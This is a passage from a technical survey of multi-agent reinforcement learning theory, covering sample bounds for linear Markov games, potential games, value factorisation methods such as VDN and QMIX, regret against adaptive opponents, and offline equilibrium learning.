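Their algorithm keeps a core set for each player and step, a short list of state-action pairs whose features cover the others well. If φᵢᵀΛ⁻¹φᵢ is large for one of a player's state-action pairs, where Λ is now built from only the core set, the algorithm adds that pair to the list. A core set needs only about d pairs, up to logarithmic factors. Once the sets are ready, the algorithm works backwards through the steps. It samples only from the core sets while the other players follow their current policies, and the players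 again update their policies with exponential weights. If a sample leads to a state that the core sets do not cover, the algorithm adds pairs from that state and restarts the backward pass. It restarts at most about mHd times.

The final policy might still lead to poorly covered states, so the players test it by playing it many times. A CCE also depends on the states a deviating player could reach, so the algorithm learns an approximate best response for each player and tests these as well.

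The number of samples is

m²d³H⁶/ε² × min{log S/d, A},

so it is m²d²H⁶ log S/ε² unless the number of states is exponentially large. This holds as long as the minimum is at most 1/ε². Beyond that, the guarantee gets much worse, at m²d⁵H¹⁴/ε⁶, but it no longer depends on the number of states or actions. If the simulator can start from any state at all, restarts become unnecessary, which saves a factor of about mdH. For a moderate number of states the result is mdH⁵ log S/ε², close to the lower bound of dH⁴/ε² that follows from the tabular case.

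The table compares the four bounds for Markov CCEs. It leaves out constants and logarithms, including log S in the last two rows.

| Algorithm | Access to the game | Episodes or samples | d = H = m = 10, A = 5, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReFI | play only | m⁴H¹⁰d⁴/ε⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| AVLPR | play only | d⁴H⁶m²A⁵/ε² | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Dai and colleagues | play only | m⁴d⁵H⁶/ε² | 10¹⁵ |
| Fan and colleagues | return to visited states | m²d²H⁶/ε² | 10¹⁰ |

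The last figure applies to games with up to about 22,000 states, because log S/d exceeds 1/ε² = 1 in larger ones. With ε = 0.1, 1/ε² is 100, and the better bound always applies because A is only 5.

None of these bounds depends exponentially on the number of players, but tabular methods have smaller bounds when there are few states. The tabular versions of policy replay in the two 2023 papers need H⁶S²A/ε² episodes to find a Markov CCE. For 10,000 states and the other numbers in the table, this is 5 × 10¹⁴, below all three bounds for learning by play. V-learning, which outputs a non-Markov policy, needs 5 × 10⁹, and its bound stays below 10¹⁵ until the game has about two billion states. Features are useful in games with far more states than that, such as Go, where log S is only about 400.

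Fan et al. and Dai et al. both list the open problem of proving a bound with rate 1/ε², no dependence on S, and no polynomial dependence on A.

### General function classes and a weaker equilibrium

Like OMNI-VI, AVLPR is hard to extend beyond linear features because its value estimates contain bonuses. Wang and colleagues therefore designed a second algorithm, DOPMD (Decentralized Optimistic Policy Mirror Descent), which uses neither bonuses at each state nor stage games.

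In DOPMD, player i has a class Fᵢ of candidate marginal action-values and a class Πᵢ of Markov policies. DOPMD assumes completeness only for functions in Fᵢ and policies in the players' classes, whereas AVLPR needs it for any next-step function. It also assumes that the Bellman eluder dimension dᵢ is small in the one-player problem player i faces when the others fix their policies. This dimension limits how often a function that fits the earlier data can turn out to be wrong on new data.

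Each player keeps a probability distribution over the policies in Πᵢ. A round has three parts.

1. Each player draws a policy from its distribution.
2. The players take turns exploring. While the others hold their policies fixed, player i repeatedly plays the policy in Πᵢ whose value is most uncertain, judging by the candidate functions that fit the data. This yields good optimistic estimates for all of player i's policies at once.
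3. Each player gives more probability to policies with higher estimates, using exponential weights.

The output is the average of the players' distributions over all rounds. The outer loop resembles that of *Decentralized Optimistic Hyperpolicy Mirror Descent*, which uses functions of the joint action. DOPMD needs about

H⁶ (Σᵢ dᵢ) log²(Σᵢ |Πᵢ||Fᵢ|)/ε⁴

episodes, and the players need no communication or shared randomness while they learn.

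The result is a policy-restricted CCE, in which no player can gain by switching to another policy in its class Πᵢ. This is weaker than a CCE even if the class contains every Markov policy. Take a game with a single state and two actions, in which player 1 earns 1 at each step if the actions match and player 2 always earns nothing. Suppose player 2 picks one of the actions at random at the start and plays it in every step, while player 1 randomises evenly at each step. Player 1 then earns H/2 on average over H steps. No Markov policy does better, because it cannot use what happened earlier. But a player 1 who remembers the first step knows player 2's action from then on and earns H − 1/2 on average. With H = 10, player 1 gains 4.5 by deviating, even though the original policy is an exact policy-restricted CCE. For every H above 2, Wang and colleagues construct a game in which the gain is at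 least H/4.

In return, DOPMD covers games that AVLPR probably cannot. The main example is linear quadratic games, a standard model in control theory. In these games, states and actions are vectors, the next state is a linear function of both plus noise, and rewards are quadratic. If every player uses linear policies, the dimension dᵢ is about the square of the combined number of entries in the state and player i's action. The bonus that AVLPR adds would make the value estimates non-quadratic, so they would fall outside the class. DOPMD also handles generalised linear models, which apply a fixed non-linear function to a linear one.

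The logarithm in the bound keeps the number of samples reasonable for very large policy classes, but the algorithm still needs a lot of computation because it keeps a probability for every policy in Πᵢ and evaluates them all in each round. Wang and colleagues list a more efficient version as future work.

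## Games with a shared reward or a potential function

The algorithms of the previous section find coarse correlated equilibria, which players can generally carry out only with shared randomness. When the players' interests are aligned in a certain way, the same per-player features are enough to find a pure Nash equilibrium, in which every player has a fixed action for each state and step.

### Potential functions

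In a common-reward game, also known as a cooperative game, all players receive the same reward. A Markov potential game is more general. It has a function Φ of the players' product policy, and when one player alone changes policy, Φ changes by exactly as much as that player's value:

V₁,ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − V₁,ᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every player i.

In a common-reward game, the potential Φ is the shared value. Congestion games have a potential even though the players' rewards differ. For example, a road that gives a reward of 0.3 to a single user, or 0.1 each to two users, adds 0.3 to the potential when it has one user and 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 when it has two. A player who joins as the second user gets a reward of 0.1, which is also the increase in the potential.

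Players can therefore reach a pure Nash equilibrium by improving their policies one at a time. They start from any deterministic policies, and at each step one player who can gain switches to a deterministic best response. Φ rises by that player's gain, so the players never return to an earlier joint policy. Since there are finitely many deterministic policies, the process must end, and it ends only when no player can gain. Without a potential function, the process can cycle forever, as it does in rock, paper, scissors.

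A Markov game can lack a potential even if the rewards in each state have one. Suppose matching actions at step 1 lead to a state where player 1 earns 1 and player 2 earns nothing, and other actions lead to a state where the payoffs are reversed. No action affects the reward in any state, so a constant function is a potential for each state's rewards. But the whole game is matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium and therefore no potential. According to *Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics* (2023), it is hard to check whether a general Markov game has a potential.

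### Lin-Nash-CA

*When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (Song, Mei and Bai, 2021) turned one-at-a-time improvement into Nash-CA (Nash coordinate ascent), a learning algorithm for tabular games. Cui and colleagues extended it to independent linear Markov games as Lin-Nash-CA. The algorithm keeps one deterministic policy per player, and each round has three steps.

1. The players play their current policies for about H²/ε² episodes and average each player's total reward.
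2. Each player in turn looks for a better policy while the others keep theirs fixed. This is a linear one-player problem in the player's own features, and a one-player algorithm solves it to within ε/8. The players then test the new policy for another H²/ε² episodes or so.
3. If the largest measured gain exceeds ε/2, the player with that gain adopts the new policy and the others keep their old ones. Otherwise the algorithm stops and outputs the current policies.

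If the averages are accurate to within ε/8, a measured gain above ε/2 is a true gain above ε/4, so every switch raises Φ by at least ε/4. With rewards between 0 and 1, Φ has a range of at most mH, because changing one player's policy at a time turns any product policy into any other in at most m steps, and each step changes Φ by at most H. The algorithm therefore makes at most 4mH/ε switches, so the 5mH/ε rounds it allows are enough. When it stops, no new policy gains more than 3ε/4, and a true best response gains at most ε/8 more than that, so the policies form an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium.

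For the one-player problems, Cui and colleagues use a single-player version of PReFI, which needs H⁶d⁴/ε² episodes. With m such problems in each of about mH/ε rounds, the total is

m²H⁷d⁴/ε³

episodes. For d = H = m = 10 and ε = 1, this is 10¹³, against 10¹⁸ for PReFI's bound on learning a CCE. Other one-player algorithms can take PReFI's place. If the features are exact, LSVI-UCB with its d³H⁴/ε² episodes would reduce the total to m²H⁵d³/ε³, or 10¹⁰. As with PReFI, the features need to be accurate only against the policies that the algorithm passes through, and small errors in them do little harm.

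In a congestion game with m players, F facilities and total rewards of at most 1, each best response is a linear bandit problem, and the algorithm needs m²F²/ε³ episodes. With ten players, ten facilities and ε = 0.1, that is 10⁷ episodes. The best earlier decentralised algorithm had a bound of m¹²F⁶/ε⁶, or 10²⁴ episodes. A centralised algorithm needs only m²F/ε², or 10⁵.

The rate 1/ε³ may not be optimal. In the tabular case, the upper bound of Song, Mei and Bai contains the sum of the players' numbers of actions divided by ε³, while their lower bound for pure equilibria of common-reward games contains the same sum divided by ε².

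Policy-gradient methods, in which all players adjust their policies at once in small steps, also converge in potential games. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (2022) proves bounds of order 1/ε⁵ to 1/ε⁷ for such a method with function approximation. The bounds contain a distribution mismatch coefficient, and Cui and colleagues point out that it can be arbitrarily large because the method does not explore.

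### Equilibria below the team optimum

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but a team may need several players to change strategies at once to increase its shared reward. In this one-step game, both players receive the payoff shown.

| | Player 2: action 1 | Player 2: action 2 | Player 2: action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: action 1 | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Player 1: action 2 | −12 | 0 | 0 |
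| Player 1: action 3 | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The best joint action has a payoff of 8, but the four cells with payoff 0 are also pure equilibria, since a player who moves alone from one of them to action 1 lowers the payoff to −12. If Lin-Nash-CA starts in one of these four cells, it stays there. If it starts in a cell with payoff −12, it reaches the optimum, because the player with the larger gain moves.

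No algorithm can find the team optimum from few samples in every game with a shared reward. Suppose ten players have five actions each, and only one unknown joint action out of 9,765,625 gives a reward of 1 while all the others give 0. Finding that action takes about five million episodes on average, although almost every joint action is an exact equilibrium. To find the team optimum from fewer samples, a learner has to assume something about how the joint value depends on the individual actions.

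### Additive and monotonic factorisation

Deep learning for cooperative games usually makes such an assumption through value factorisation. The learner trains one joint action-value function Q_tot on the shared reward and builds it from one function Qᵢ per player. The learner may use all available information during training. Afterwards, each player chooses the action with the largest Qᵢ given its own observations. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026), which concerns communication within teams of language-model agents, sets out the same framework.

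Value-decomposition networks (VDN) use a sum,

Q_tot(s, a) = Q₁(s, a₁) + … + Qₘ(s, aₘ).

QMIX replaces the sum with a neural network that takes the individual values and the state as inputs and whose output never decreases when an individual value increases. Both the sum and the network satisfy the individual-global-max (IGM) condition, which requires the players' separate greedy actions to form a joint action that maximises Q_tot. Training minimises the squared difference between Q_tot and a regression target, which is the reward plus the discounted maximum of Q_tot at the next state (*Beyond Monotonicity*, 2025). IGM makes this maximum quick to compute. With ten players and five actions each, finding the maximising joint action takes 50 evaluations of individual functions, whereas a general function would need almost ten million evaluations.

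Unlike the marginal action-values of the previous section, each Qᵢ is just a part of a fit to the joint value.

### What the fits do to the 3 × 3 game

If all nine joint actions are equally common in the data, the least-squares additive fit for a cell is its row average plus its column average minus the overall average. Row 1 and column 1 average −16/3, the other rows and columns average −4, and the overall average is −40/9. The fit is therefore −32/3 + 40/9 = −6.22 for the best cell and −8 + 40/9 = −3.56 for the four zero cells. Players who act greedily on this fit choose one of the zero cells and receive 0 instead of 8.

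Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) trained deep networks on this game in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*. VDN came within 0.01 of the exact additive fit. They also trained QPLEX (2020), which can represent every function that satisfies the IGM condition.

| Joint action | True payoff | Additive fit | QMIX | QPLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both choose action 1 | 8 | −6.22 | −7.98 | 7.98 |
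| exactly one chooses action 1 | −12 | −4.89 | −7.98 | about −12.1 |
| neither chooses action 1 | 0 | −3.56 | 0.00 | about 0 |

QMIX ranked action 1 lowest for both players. The best cell, where both play action 1, then cannot have a higher value than the other four cells in its row and column, so the fit gives all five their average, −8. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that no monotonic function can express these payoffs, which is only part of the reason. A monotonic function can also rank action 1 highest, with the value 8 in the best cell and −6 everywhere else. Its total squared error is 288, against 320 for the fit that QMIX found, and its greedy joint action is optimal. Training therefore seems to have settled on a worse solution than the function class allows.

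In games with several steps, a bad fit also distorts earlier decisions. In an experiment in *QMIX* (2018), player 1's first action decides which of two matrix games follows. The first always gives a reward of 7. The second gives 8 if both players choose the second action, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. The additive fit to the second game has a maximum of 6.5, so VDN chooses the first game and gets 7. QMIX can represent both games and gets 8. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that QMIX also estimated the largest payoff more accurately than VDN did on random one-step games.

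### When additive value iteration converges

Wang and colleagues analysed fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly computes targets from the current estimate and fits a new function to them, here on data from a discounted game. They assume that the players chose their actions independently when the data were collected, and that every player's observation reveals the state. If y is the regression target, the additive fit has the closed form

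Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = E[y | s, aᵢ] − (m − 1)/m · E[y | s],

apart from constants that cancel in the sum. Each player's action gets credit for the average target when the teammates act as they did in the data, minus most of the overall average. Without either assumption, a general formula is unlikely, because a single iteration can then encode any least-squares problem with binary inputs.

The additive class is not complete: the Bellman backup of an additive function need not be additive. Wang and colleagues show with a two-player example that the resulting errors can grow without limit. In an active state, the players earn 1 if both choose the first action and 0 otherwise. They stay there unless both choose the second action, which sends them to a dead state with no further rewards. They should always choose the first action, which is worth 1/(1 − γ). If V is the current estimate for the active state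 and the dead state has value 0, the four targets are 1 + γV, γV, γV and 0. With uniform data, the additive fit for the best joint action is

3/4 + (5/4)γV.

The low target for the second actions makes the fitted slope too steep, so the fit is too high at the other end. When γ exceeds 4/5, the estimate diverges from any starting point. For γ = 0.9, the true value is 10, and an estimate that starts at 10 grows to 12, then 14.25, and keeps growing. For γ = 0.7, the estimate converges to 6, but the true value is about 3.3.

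With a finite horizon the number of sweeps is limited, but the error still grows exponentially with H. Without discounting or clipping, the formula gives an estimated value of 3(1.25^H − 1), or about 25 for ten steps, although the players can earn only 10. Their greedy actions in the active state are still correct, but at an earlier step they might give up an alternative worth 15 to reach that state.

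Data from nearly greedy play make the iteration more stable. Wang and colleagues prove that if the optimal policy is unique and each player explores with a small enough probability, there is a region around the optimal values that the iteration never leaves once inside, and it contains a fixed point with the optimal policy. The 3 × 3 game shows why this guarantee is only local. By the closed form, a player prefers action 1 if the teammate chose it in more than 3/8 of the data. Uniform data give 1/3, just below the threshold. Players who choose action 1 and explore occasionally are far above the threshold and keep earning 8, while players who choose action 2 stay below it and keep earning 0. Near-greedy data can therefore trap an additive learner in the same equilibria as one-at-a-time improvement.

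How small the exploration probability must be depends on the game. For ten players with five actions, the proof requires it to be below 10⁻¹³, but in the two-state example 0.1 was small enough for stable learning.

For the class of all functions that satisfy the IGM condition, the iteration converges to the optimal values from any starting point, provided the data include every joint action. This is because the class can fit any target exactly, with Q_tot equal to the target and Qᵢ equal to 1 for player i's part of the best joint action and 0 for its other actions. But because the class contains every function of the joint action, it does not reduce the number of samples needed, and the result is essentially the convergence of tabular value iteration. Wang and colleagues assume unlimited data and leave out exploration, so they do not bound the number of episodes for either class.

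Their experiments used nine combat scenarios from the video game StarCraft II, with the full state added to each player's observations. They first trained VDN on data it collected itself, and it won between 62% and 99.6% of its games, depending on the scenario. They then trained new networks on the 20,000 to 50,000 episodes recorded during that training, without further play. VDN did poorly on this fixed dataset, while QPLEX and QTRAN, another method that aims for the whole IGM class, did best. Giving VDN and QMIX as many parameters as QPLEX helped VDN in some easy scenarios but did not close the gap. The difference between VDN's two results fits the theory, though the recorded data also contain many outdated policies, which make learning harder for other reasons.

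### Theory from 2025 and 2026

In *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement*, Chen and Peng (2025) asked when the value of a fixed policy is exactly a sum of individual functions. In their main model, each player has a local state and a local reward, and the team's reward is the sum of the local rewards. They prove that the value is such a sum for every choice of local rewards if and only if the transition matrix is separable, meaning that it is a weighted sum of products of individual transition matrices, with weights that add up to one but may be negative. The players' transitions can still be correlated, for example because a shared coin flip decides which of two rules they all follow. But the probabilities of a player's next state and action cannot depend on the other players' current states and actions. Ride-hailing violates this condition, since a driver who takes an order removes it for everyone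 else.

When the system is not separable, the error of the sum is at most proportional to the system's distance from the nearest separable matrix. Chen and Peng show that for index policies, which give each player a score and activate the players with the highest scores, the error grows only like √N in the number of players N. The error per player therefore shrinks as the team grows, which may explain why additive values work well in large ride-hailing fleets. The theorem covers evaluating a given policy, but a learner that uses additive values to improve its policy can still get stuck.

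*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the stable but inferior solutions. The paper derives a condition under which a factorised learner's greedy joint action is globally optimal, and uses examples to show why existing methods struggle to meet it. Its method, MRVF, factorises the value in several rounds, each of which must strictly improve on the previous round's greedy action. In the 3 × 3 game, only one joint action has a reward above 0, so a learner whose greedy action has reward 0 would have to find the optimum in the next round. MRVF outperformed earlier factorisation methods on one-step games of this kind, on predator-prey tasks and in StarCraft II.

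## Opponents the learner does not control

All the guarantees so far assume that someone controls every player during training. A learner that controls only player 1 cannot choose how its opponent plays, and the opponent may be strong or weak, or may change in response to the learner's play. The learner also needs a different measure of success, because the duality gap depends on both policies and the learner chooses only one of them.

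### Three benchmarks

Let πᵏ and νᵏ be the policies of the learner and the opponent in episode k. Three kinds of regret compare the learner's total reward with different benchmarks:

- Nash-value regret is Σₖ [V₁* − V₁(πᵏ, νᵏ)], where V₁* is the value of the game.
- Hindsight regret, also known as external regret, is the maximum over π of Σₖ [V₁(π, νᵏ) − V₁(πᵏ, νᵏ)]. The benchmark is the best fixed policy against what the opponent actually played.
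- Policy regret is the maximum over π of Σₖ [V₁(π, fₖ(π, …, π)) − V₁(πᵏ, νᵏ)]. The function fₖ gives the opponent's policy in episode k as a reaction to all the learner's policies so far, so the benchmark counts how the opponent would have reacted to π.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, brought policy regret from bandit problems to Markov games.

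A one-step game shows how the benchmarks differ. Player 1 earns 1 if the actions match and 0 otherwise, so the value is 1/2. The learner mixes evenly in every episode, so it earns 1/2 on average against any opponent. The table gives each benchmark's average reward per episode against three opponents.

| Opponent | Nash value | Best fixed policy in hindsight | Best fixed policy, counting reactions |
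|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the first action with probability 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Copies the learner's previous policy | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Best-responds to the learner's current policy, choosing the second action in a tie | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The copying opponent also chooses each action with probability 1/2, and no fixed policy earns more than 1/2 against that mixture. But if the learner had always chosen the first action, the opponent would have copied it, and the two would have matched from the second episode on. The best-responding opponent chooses the second action every time, so the best fixed policy in hindsight is to always choose the second action too. If the learner had done so, the opponent would have switched to the first action, and the learner would have earned nothing.

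### Guaranteeing the Nash value

Xie and colleagues adapted OMNI-VI to a learner that controls only player 1. The algorithm keeps the upper estimate Q⁺ and drops the lower one. In each state it solves the zero-sum matrix game with payoffs Q⁺, uses the game's value as V⁺, and plays player 1's equilibrium strategy. After each episode it adds the transitions, including the opponent's actions, to its regression data.

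With high probability V⁺₁ is at least V₁*, because raising the entries of a matrix never lowers the value of its game. The equilibrium strategy for Q⁺ guarantees at least V⁺ against every opponent strategy, so the average of Q⁺ over the actions played is at least V⁺. The learner's shortfall in an episode is therefore at most about twice the sum of the bonuses along the path, whatever the opponent does. The total regret is about √(d³H³T), as in self-play.

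This bound covers the learner's rewards but does not guarantee that its policy is good. A weak opponent may never exploit a flaw in that policy, and the learner then gets no data about the flaw. But if the opponent always plays a best response, low regret means the learner's policies are hard to exploit.

For general function classes, the real opponent can take the exploiter's place in GOLF_with_Exploiter. *The Power of Exploiter* proves a regret bound of about H√(dK log(|F||G|)) when total rewards are at most 1 per episode. The conditions are weaker than in self-play because F needs to contain only Q*, and G only the Nash Bellman backups of functions in F. But the eluder-type dimension d must be defined on single points, because the learner cannot control which states and joint actions come up. Huang, Lee and colleagues proved a similar guarantee with their minimax eluder dimension.

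### Hidden actions

These algorithms fit functions of the joint action, so the learner must observe the opponent's actions. Without those observations, the learner cannot estimate the transition law even from unlimited data. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) solves this problem for tabular games with a one-player version of V-learning, which needs only the states and the learner's own actions and rewards. Its Nash-value regret grows as K^(2/3), where K is the number of episodes, and does not depend on how many actions the opponent has. With several opponents, this avoids a factor that is exponential in their number.

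The K^(2/3) rate arises because the value estimates lag behind the opponent. Suppose the learner visits some state at step 2 in each of a million episodes, and the opponent sets the loss there to 0 in the first 990,000 episodes and 1 in the last 10,000. A running average of the loss reaches only 0.01 by the end, so the estimates passed back to step 1 over those last 10,000 episodes sum to about 50, while the true losses sum to 10,000. Forgetting old data faster would reduce the lag but make the estimates noisier.

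*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) introduced a stronger benchmark, which limits the opponent's choices at each state to the strategies it actually used there. Against a fixed opponent, this is the same as the hindsight benchmark. The paper's algorithm has regret of at most about √(LK) if the opponent changes policy L times, and K^(2/3) in the worst case. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) then achieved regret of H^(3/2)S√(AK) against every opponent, for S states and A learner actions. Its algorithm learns which of many candidate tables of future losses to use and how to act under each. There can be up to (HK + 1)^S tables, so the algorithm is not computationally efficient.

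### Why hindsight is exponentially hard

In a one-step game, exponential weights is enough to match the best fixed action in hindsight. With several steps, the problem can be exponentially hard. The next example uses a combination lock from Tian and colleagues and an order of moves from *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022).

The lock has n binary digits and a secret combination that never changes. At each digit the learner sees a label, 0 or 1, and chooses an action. The right action is the secret digit if the label is 0 and the other action if the label is 1. The next state records the learner's action, and the opponent then picks the next label. Before each episode the opponent draws a random string of labels. It follows the string until the learner's first mistake, then picks the opposite of each remaining label. At the end, the opponent gives a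 reward of 1 if the learner made no mistake and 0 otherwise.

Every label looks like a fair coin flip to the learner, whether or not it has made a mistake, so only the final payment carries information. With 20 binary digits there are about a million combinations, and the learner needs about half a million episodes on average to find the right one. The fixed policy that plays the right combination would have earned 1 in each of those episodes. Seeing the opponent's actions does not help, because each action only selects the next label. The Nash value is 0 because the opponent can always refuse to pay, so Nash-value regret is never positive here.

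Tian and colleagues used the lock to prove that with hidden actions, hindsight regret is at least of order min{√(2ᴴK), K}. Liu, Wang and Jin proved two lower bounds that hold even when the learner sees the opponent's actions:

- An opponent who draws one of only H Markov policies at random before each episode can force a regret of order min{K, 2ᴴ}/H. Such an opponent can simulate a latent Markov decision process, in which the learner faces one of several environments each time without knowing which.
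- An opponent who always uses the same history-dependent policy can force a regret of order min{K, 2ᴴ} in a game of constant size. This opponent can simulate a problem with hidden states, by choosing each observation with the right probability given everything that has happened.

Liu, Luo and colleagues say that sublinear hindsight regret is well established when the learner sees the opponent's actions, but the two lower bounds show that this does not hold in general.

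### Revealed policies and DORIS

The lock becomes easy if the opponent reveals its policy after each episode. Each digit has four label-action pairs, and the opponent treats exactly one of them differently, so seeing a single policy is enough to learn the whole combination.

Liu, Wang and Jin use this information in an algorithm that, like MAMEX, treats each policy in a class Π as a single action. After episode k, it computes an optimistic estimate V̄ᵏ(π) of what every policy π would have earned against νᵏ, and it gives more probability to policies with high estimates. The regret against any fixed π is the sum of three parts:

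Σₖ [V₁(π, νᵏ) − V̄ᵏ(π)] + Σₖ [V̄ᵏ(π) − V̄ᵏ(πᵏ)] + Σₖ [V̄ᵏ(πᵏ) − V₁(πᵏ, νᵏ)].

Optimism makes the first sum at most zero. Exponential weights keeps the middle sum below about H√(K log|Π|). The last sum contains errors only for policies that the learner played, and the data from those episodes reduce these errors. In the tabular setting with Markov policies, the regret is about √(H⁴S²AK), where A now counts joint actions. The opponent may use any policies, including history-dependent ones.

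If the benchmark also includes history-dependent policies, the opponent must have a limited number of policies. Liu, Wang and Jin show why with a one-state game that pays the learner only if its action matches the opponent's at the last step. The opponent draws a random sequence of H binary actions for each episode, so the learner earns 1/2 on average. But with H = 40 and a thousand episodes, the opponent's first 39 actions are almost certainly different in every episode, so some fixed history-dependent policy would have predicted the opponent's last action each time.

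DORIS, from *Decentralized Optimistic Hyperpolicy Mirror Descent*, extends the approach to general function classes. It keeps a probability distribution over Π, called a hyperpolicy.

1. The learner draws πᵏ from the hyperpolicy and plays it, and the opponent then reveals νᵏ.
2. For every π in Π, the learner looks for functions of the state and joint action that fit the data so far, with Bellman backups that follow π and νᵏ. The largest initial value among these functions is the optimistic estimate.
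3. The learner updates the hyperpolicy by mirror descent, which here amounts to exponential weights.

The regret grows as √K if the function classes satisfy the usual conditions and have a low Bellman evaluation eluder dimension, which measures the errors in these policy evaluations. As with DOPMD, the bound depends only logarithmically on the number of policies, but the algorithm has to evaluate every policy.

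This much computation is probably unavoidable in general, for value iteration or any other method. Liu, Wang and Jin proved that a polynomial-time algorithm with sublinear hindsight regret would make every problem in NP solvable in randomised polynomial time. This holds even if the learner knows the game and the opponent reveals its policies, which come from a known set of about H Markov policies.

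Few real opponents would reveal their policies, but DORIS also applies to one-player problems with constraints, which become zero-sum games against a fictitious opponent. The learner computes this opponent's policy itself, so no one has to reveal it.

### When every player learns

If all players run DORIS, the average of their joint policies over the episodes is an approximate policy-restricted CCE, like the output of DOPMD. Fast no-regret algorithms exist for matrix games, but *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) shows that the players of a general-sum Markov game cannot all achieve low regret efficiently, even when they need to do so only against each other, if a deviating player may use the history of the episode.

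No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee both players sublinear regret in every two-player Markov game when they play Markov policies, unless every PPAD problem can be solved in polynomial time. With three players, the same is true for arbitrary policies, under a slightly stronger assumption. If the game is unknown and has m players, any algorithm needs a number of episodes exponential in m to guarantee every player sublinear regret, regardless of computing power. All three results hold even if one central algorithm chooses everyone's policies.

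The proof starts from the fact that low regret over K episodes gives a CCE that mixes only K product policies. A deviating player can watch the others and learn to predict their actions almost as well as if it knew which of the K policies they had drawn. Its total extra prediction error grows only as log K, which is small relative to the length of a long episode. Given the drawn policy, the other players randomise independently, so their actions are uncorrelated. If the deviating player still cannot gain, play must be close to a Nash equilibrium at some point in the episode. Foster, Golowich and Kakade turn any two-player matrix game into a Markov game where this argument yields an approximate Nash equilibrium of the matrix game, and finding one is PPAD-hard.

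V-learning and the tabular algorithm of Daskalakis and colleagues still find CCEs in polynomial time, because they do not need low regret during learning. They also output a much larger mixture, because the players draw a new policy at each step. With a thousand stored policies per step and ten steps, there are up to 10³⁰ combinations. A deviating player who works out the current draw therefore learns little about the next one. The hardness result also implies that the policies V-learning plays during learning cannot in general have sublinear regret for every player, unless PPAD problems are easy.

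### Opponents who react

Policy regret is the natural benchmark for an opponent who adapts to the learner, but low policy regret is impossible without restrictions on how the opponent reacts. Nguyen-Tang and Arora show this for tabular games in three cases:

- An opponent with unlimited memory can hold the learner's first policy against it forever, so the regret grows in proportion to K.
- An opponent who ignores the learner but keeps changing makes policy regret the same as hindsight regret, which brings back the exponential lower bounds.
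- An opponent with a fixed reaction rule that depends only on the learner's current policy may still react to each policy in an unrelated way. The learner then has to try the policies one by one, and there are exponentially many.

They therefore assume that the opponent follows a fixed rule, remembers at most m policies and reacts similarly to similar policies. When m = 1 and K is large, the regret is about √(H⁵SA²BK), where B is the number of opponent actions.

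*Policy-Regret Minimization in Markov Games with Function Approximation* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2025) obtained the √K rate for large state spaces under an eluder-type condition. Its framework depends on learning how the opponent reacts.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extended the theory to games in which each player sees only partial signals of the state. The analysis needs two main assumptions. First, the opponent must react similarly to any two learner policies that lead to similar predictions of the learner's actions, given what the opponent has seen. Second, short sequences of the learner's own observations must be informative enough to distinguish different game dynamics.

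Under these assumptions, the learner can estimate the game and the opponent's reaction rule separately by maximum likelihood. It picks the most optimistic model that fits the data and plays the best policy for that model for a whole epoch. Epochs can be up to twice as long each time, but the learner ends one early if the data contradict the model. Long epochs are useful because an opponent with a memory of m episodes settles into a stable reaction only after m episodes of the same policy. The regret is about

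H√(Hβd_E K) + mH log K,

where d_E is an eluder-type dimension of the models and β is the tolerance for how well a model must fit the data. For m = 5, H = 10 and a million episodes, the cost of memory is about 700 before constants, out of a possible total reward of 10 million. Arora also proves a lower bound of order √(d_E K), which holds even when the observations reveal the state and the opponent never reacts. The two bounds agree in d_E and K, but not in H or β. The results also extend to opponents who never quite forget a policy but give it geometrically less weight over time.

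## Learning an equilibrium from a fixed dataset

An offline learner receives a fixed dataset of past play, such as the logs of earlier matches, and has to output an equilibrium without playing any episodes. Unlike a learner that faces an uncontrolled opponent, it cannot choose even its own actions, so it cannot use a bonus to explore unfamiliar states. Its success therefore depends on which states and actions the data contain.

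With one player, data that cover an optimal policy are enough to learn a near-optimal one. The learner estimates the value of every policy pessimistically, subtracting more where the data are thin, and picks the policy with the highest estimate. That estimate is at least close to the optimal value because the data cover an optimal policy, and the chosen policy is worth at least its estimate because the estimates are pessimistic. In a game, data that cover only an equilibrium are not enough to learn one.

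### The missing deviation

*When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) proves this with two matrix games that differ in one payoff. Player 1 chooses the row and maximises the payoff.

| Joint action | Game 1 | Game 2 | In the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| row 1, column 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | yes |
| row 1, column 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| row 2, column 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| row 2, column 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | yes |

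The equilibrium is row 1 with column 1 in game 1, and row 2 with column 2 in game 2. The data include both of these cells, but the games cannot be distinguished from any amount of such data. Suppose the learner outputs row 2 with probability p and column 2 with probability q. Its duality gap is at least (p + q)/4 in game 1 and at least 1/2 − (p + q)/4 in game 2. The two gaps add up to at least 1/2, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more. Mixing evenly has a gap of exactly 1/4 in both games, and pessimism does worse. A pessimistic player 1 assumes that the missing payoff is 0 and chooses row 1, while a pessimistic player 2 assumes that it is 1 and chooses column 2. The resulting gap is 1/2 in either game.

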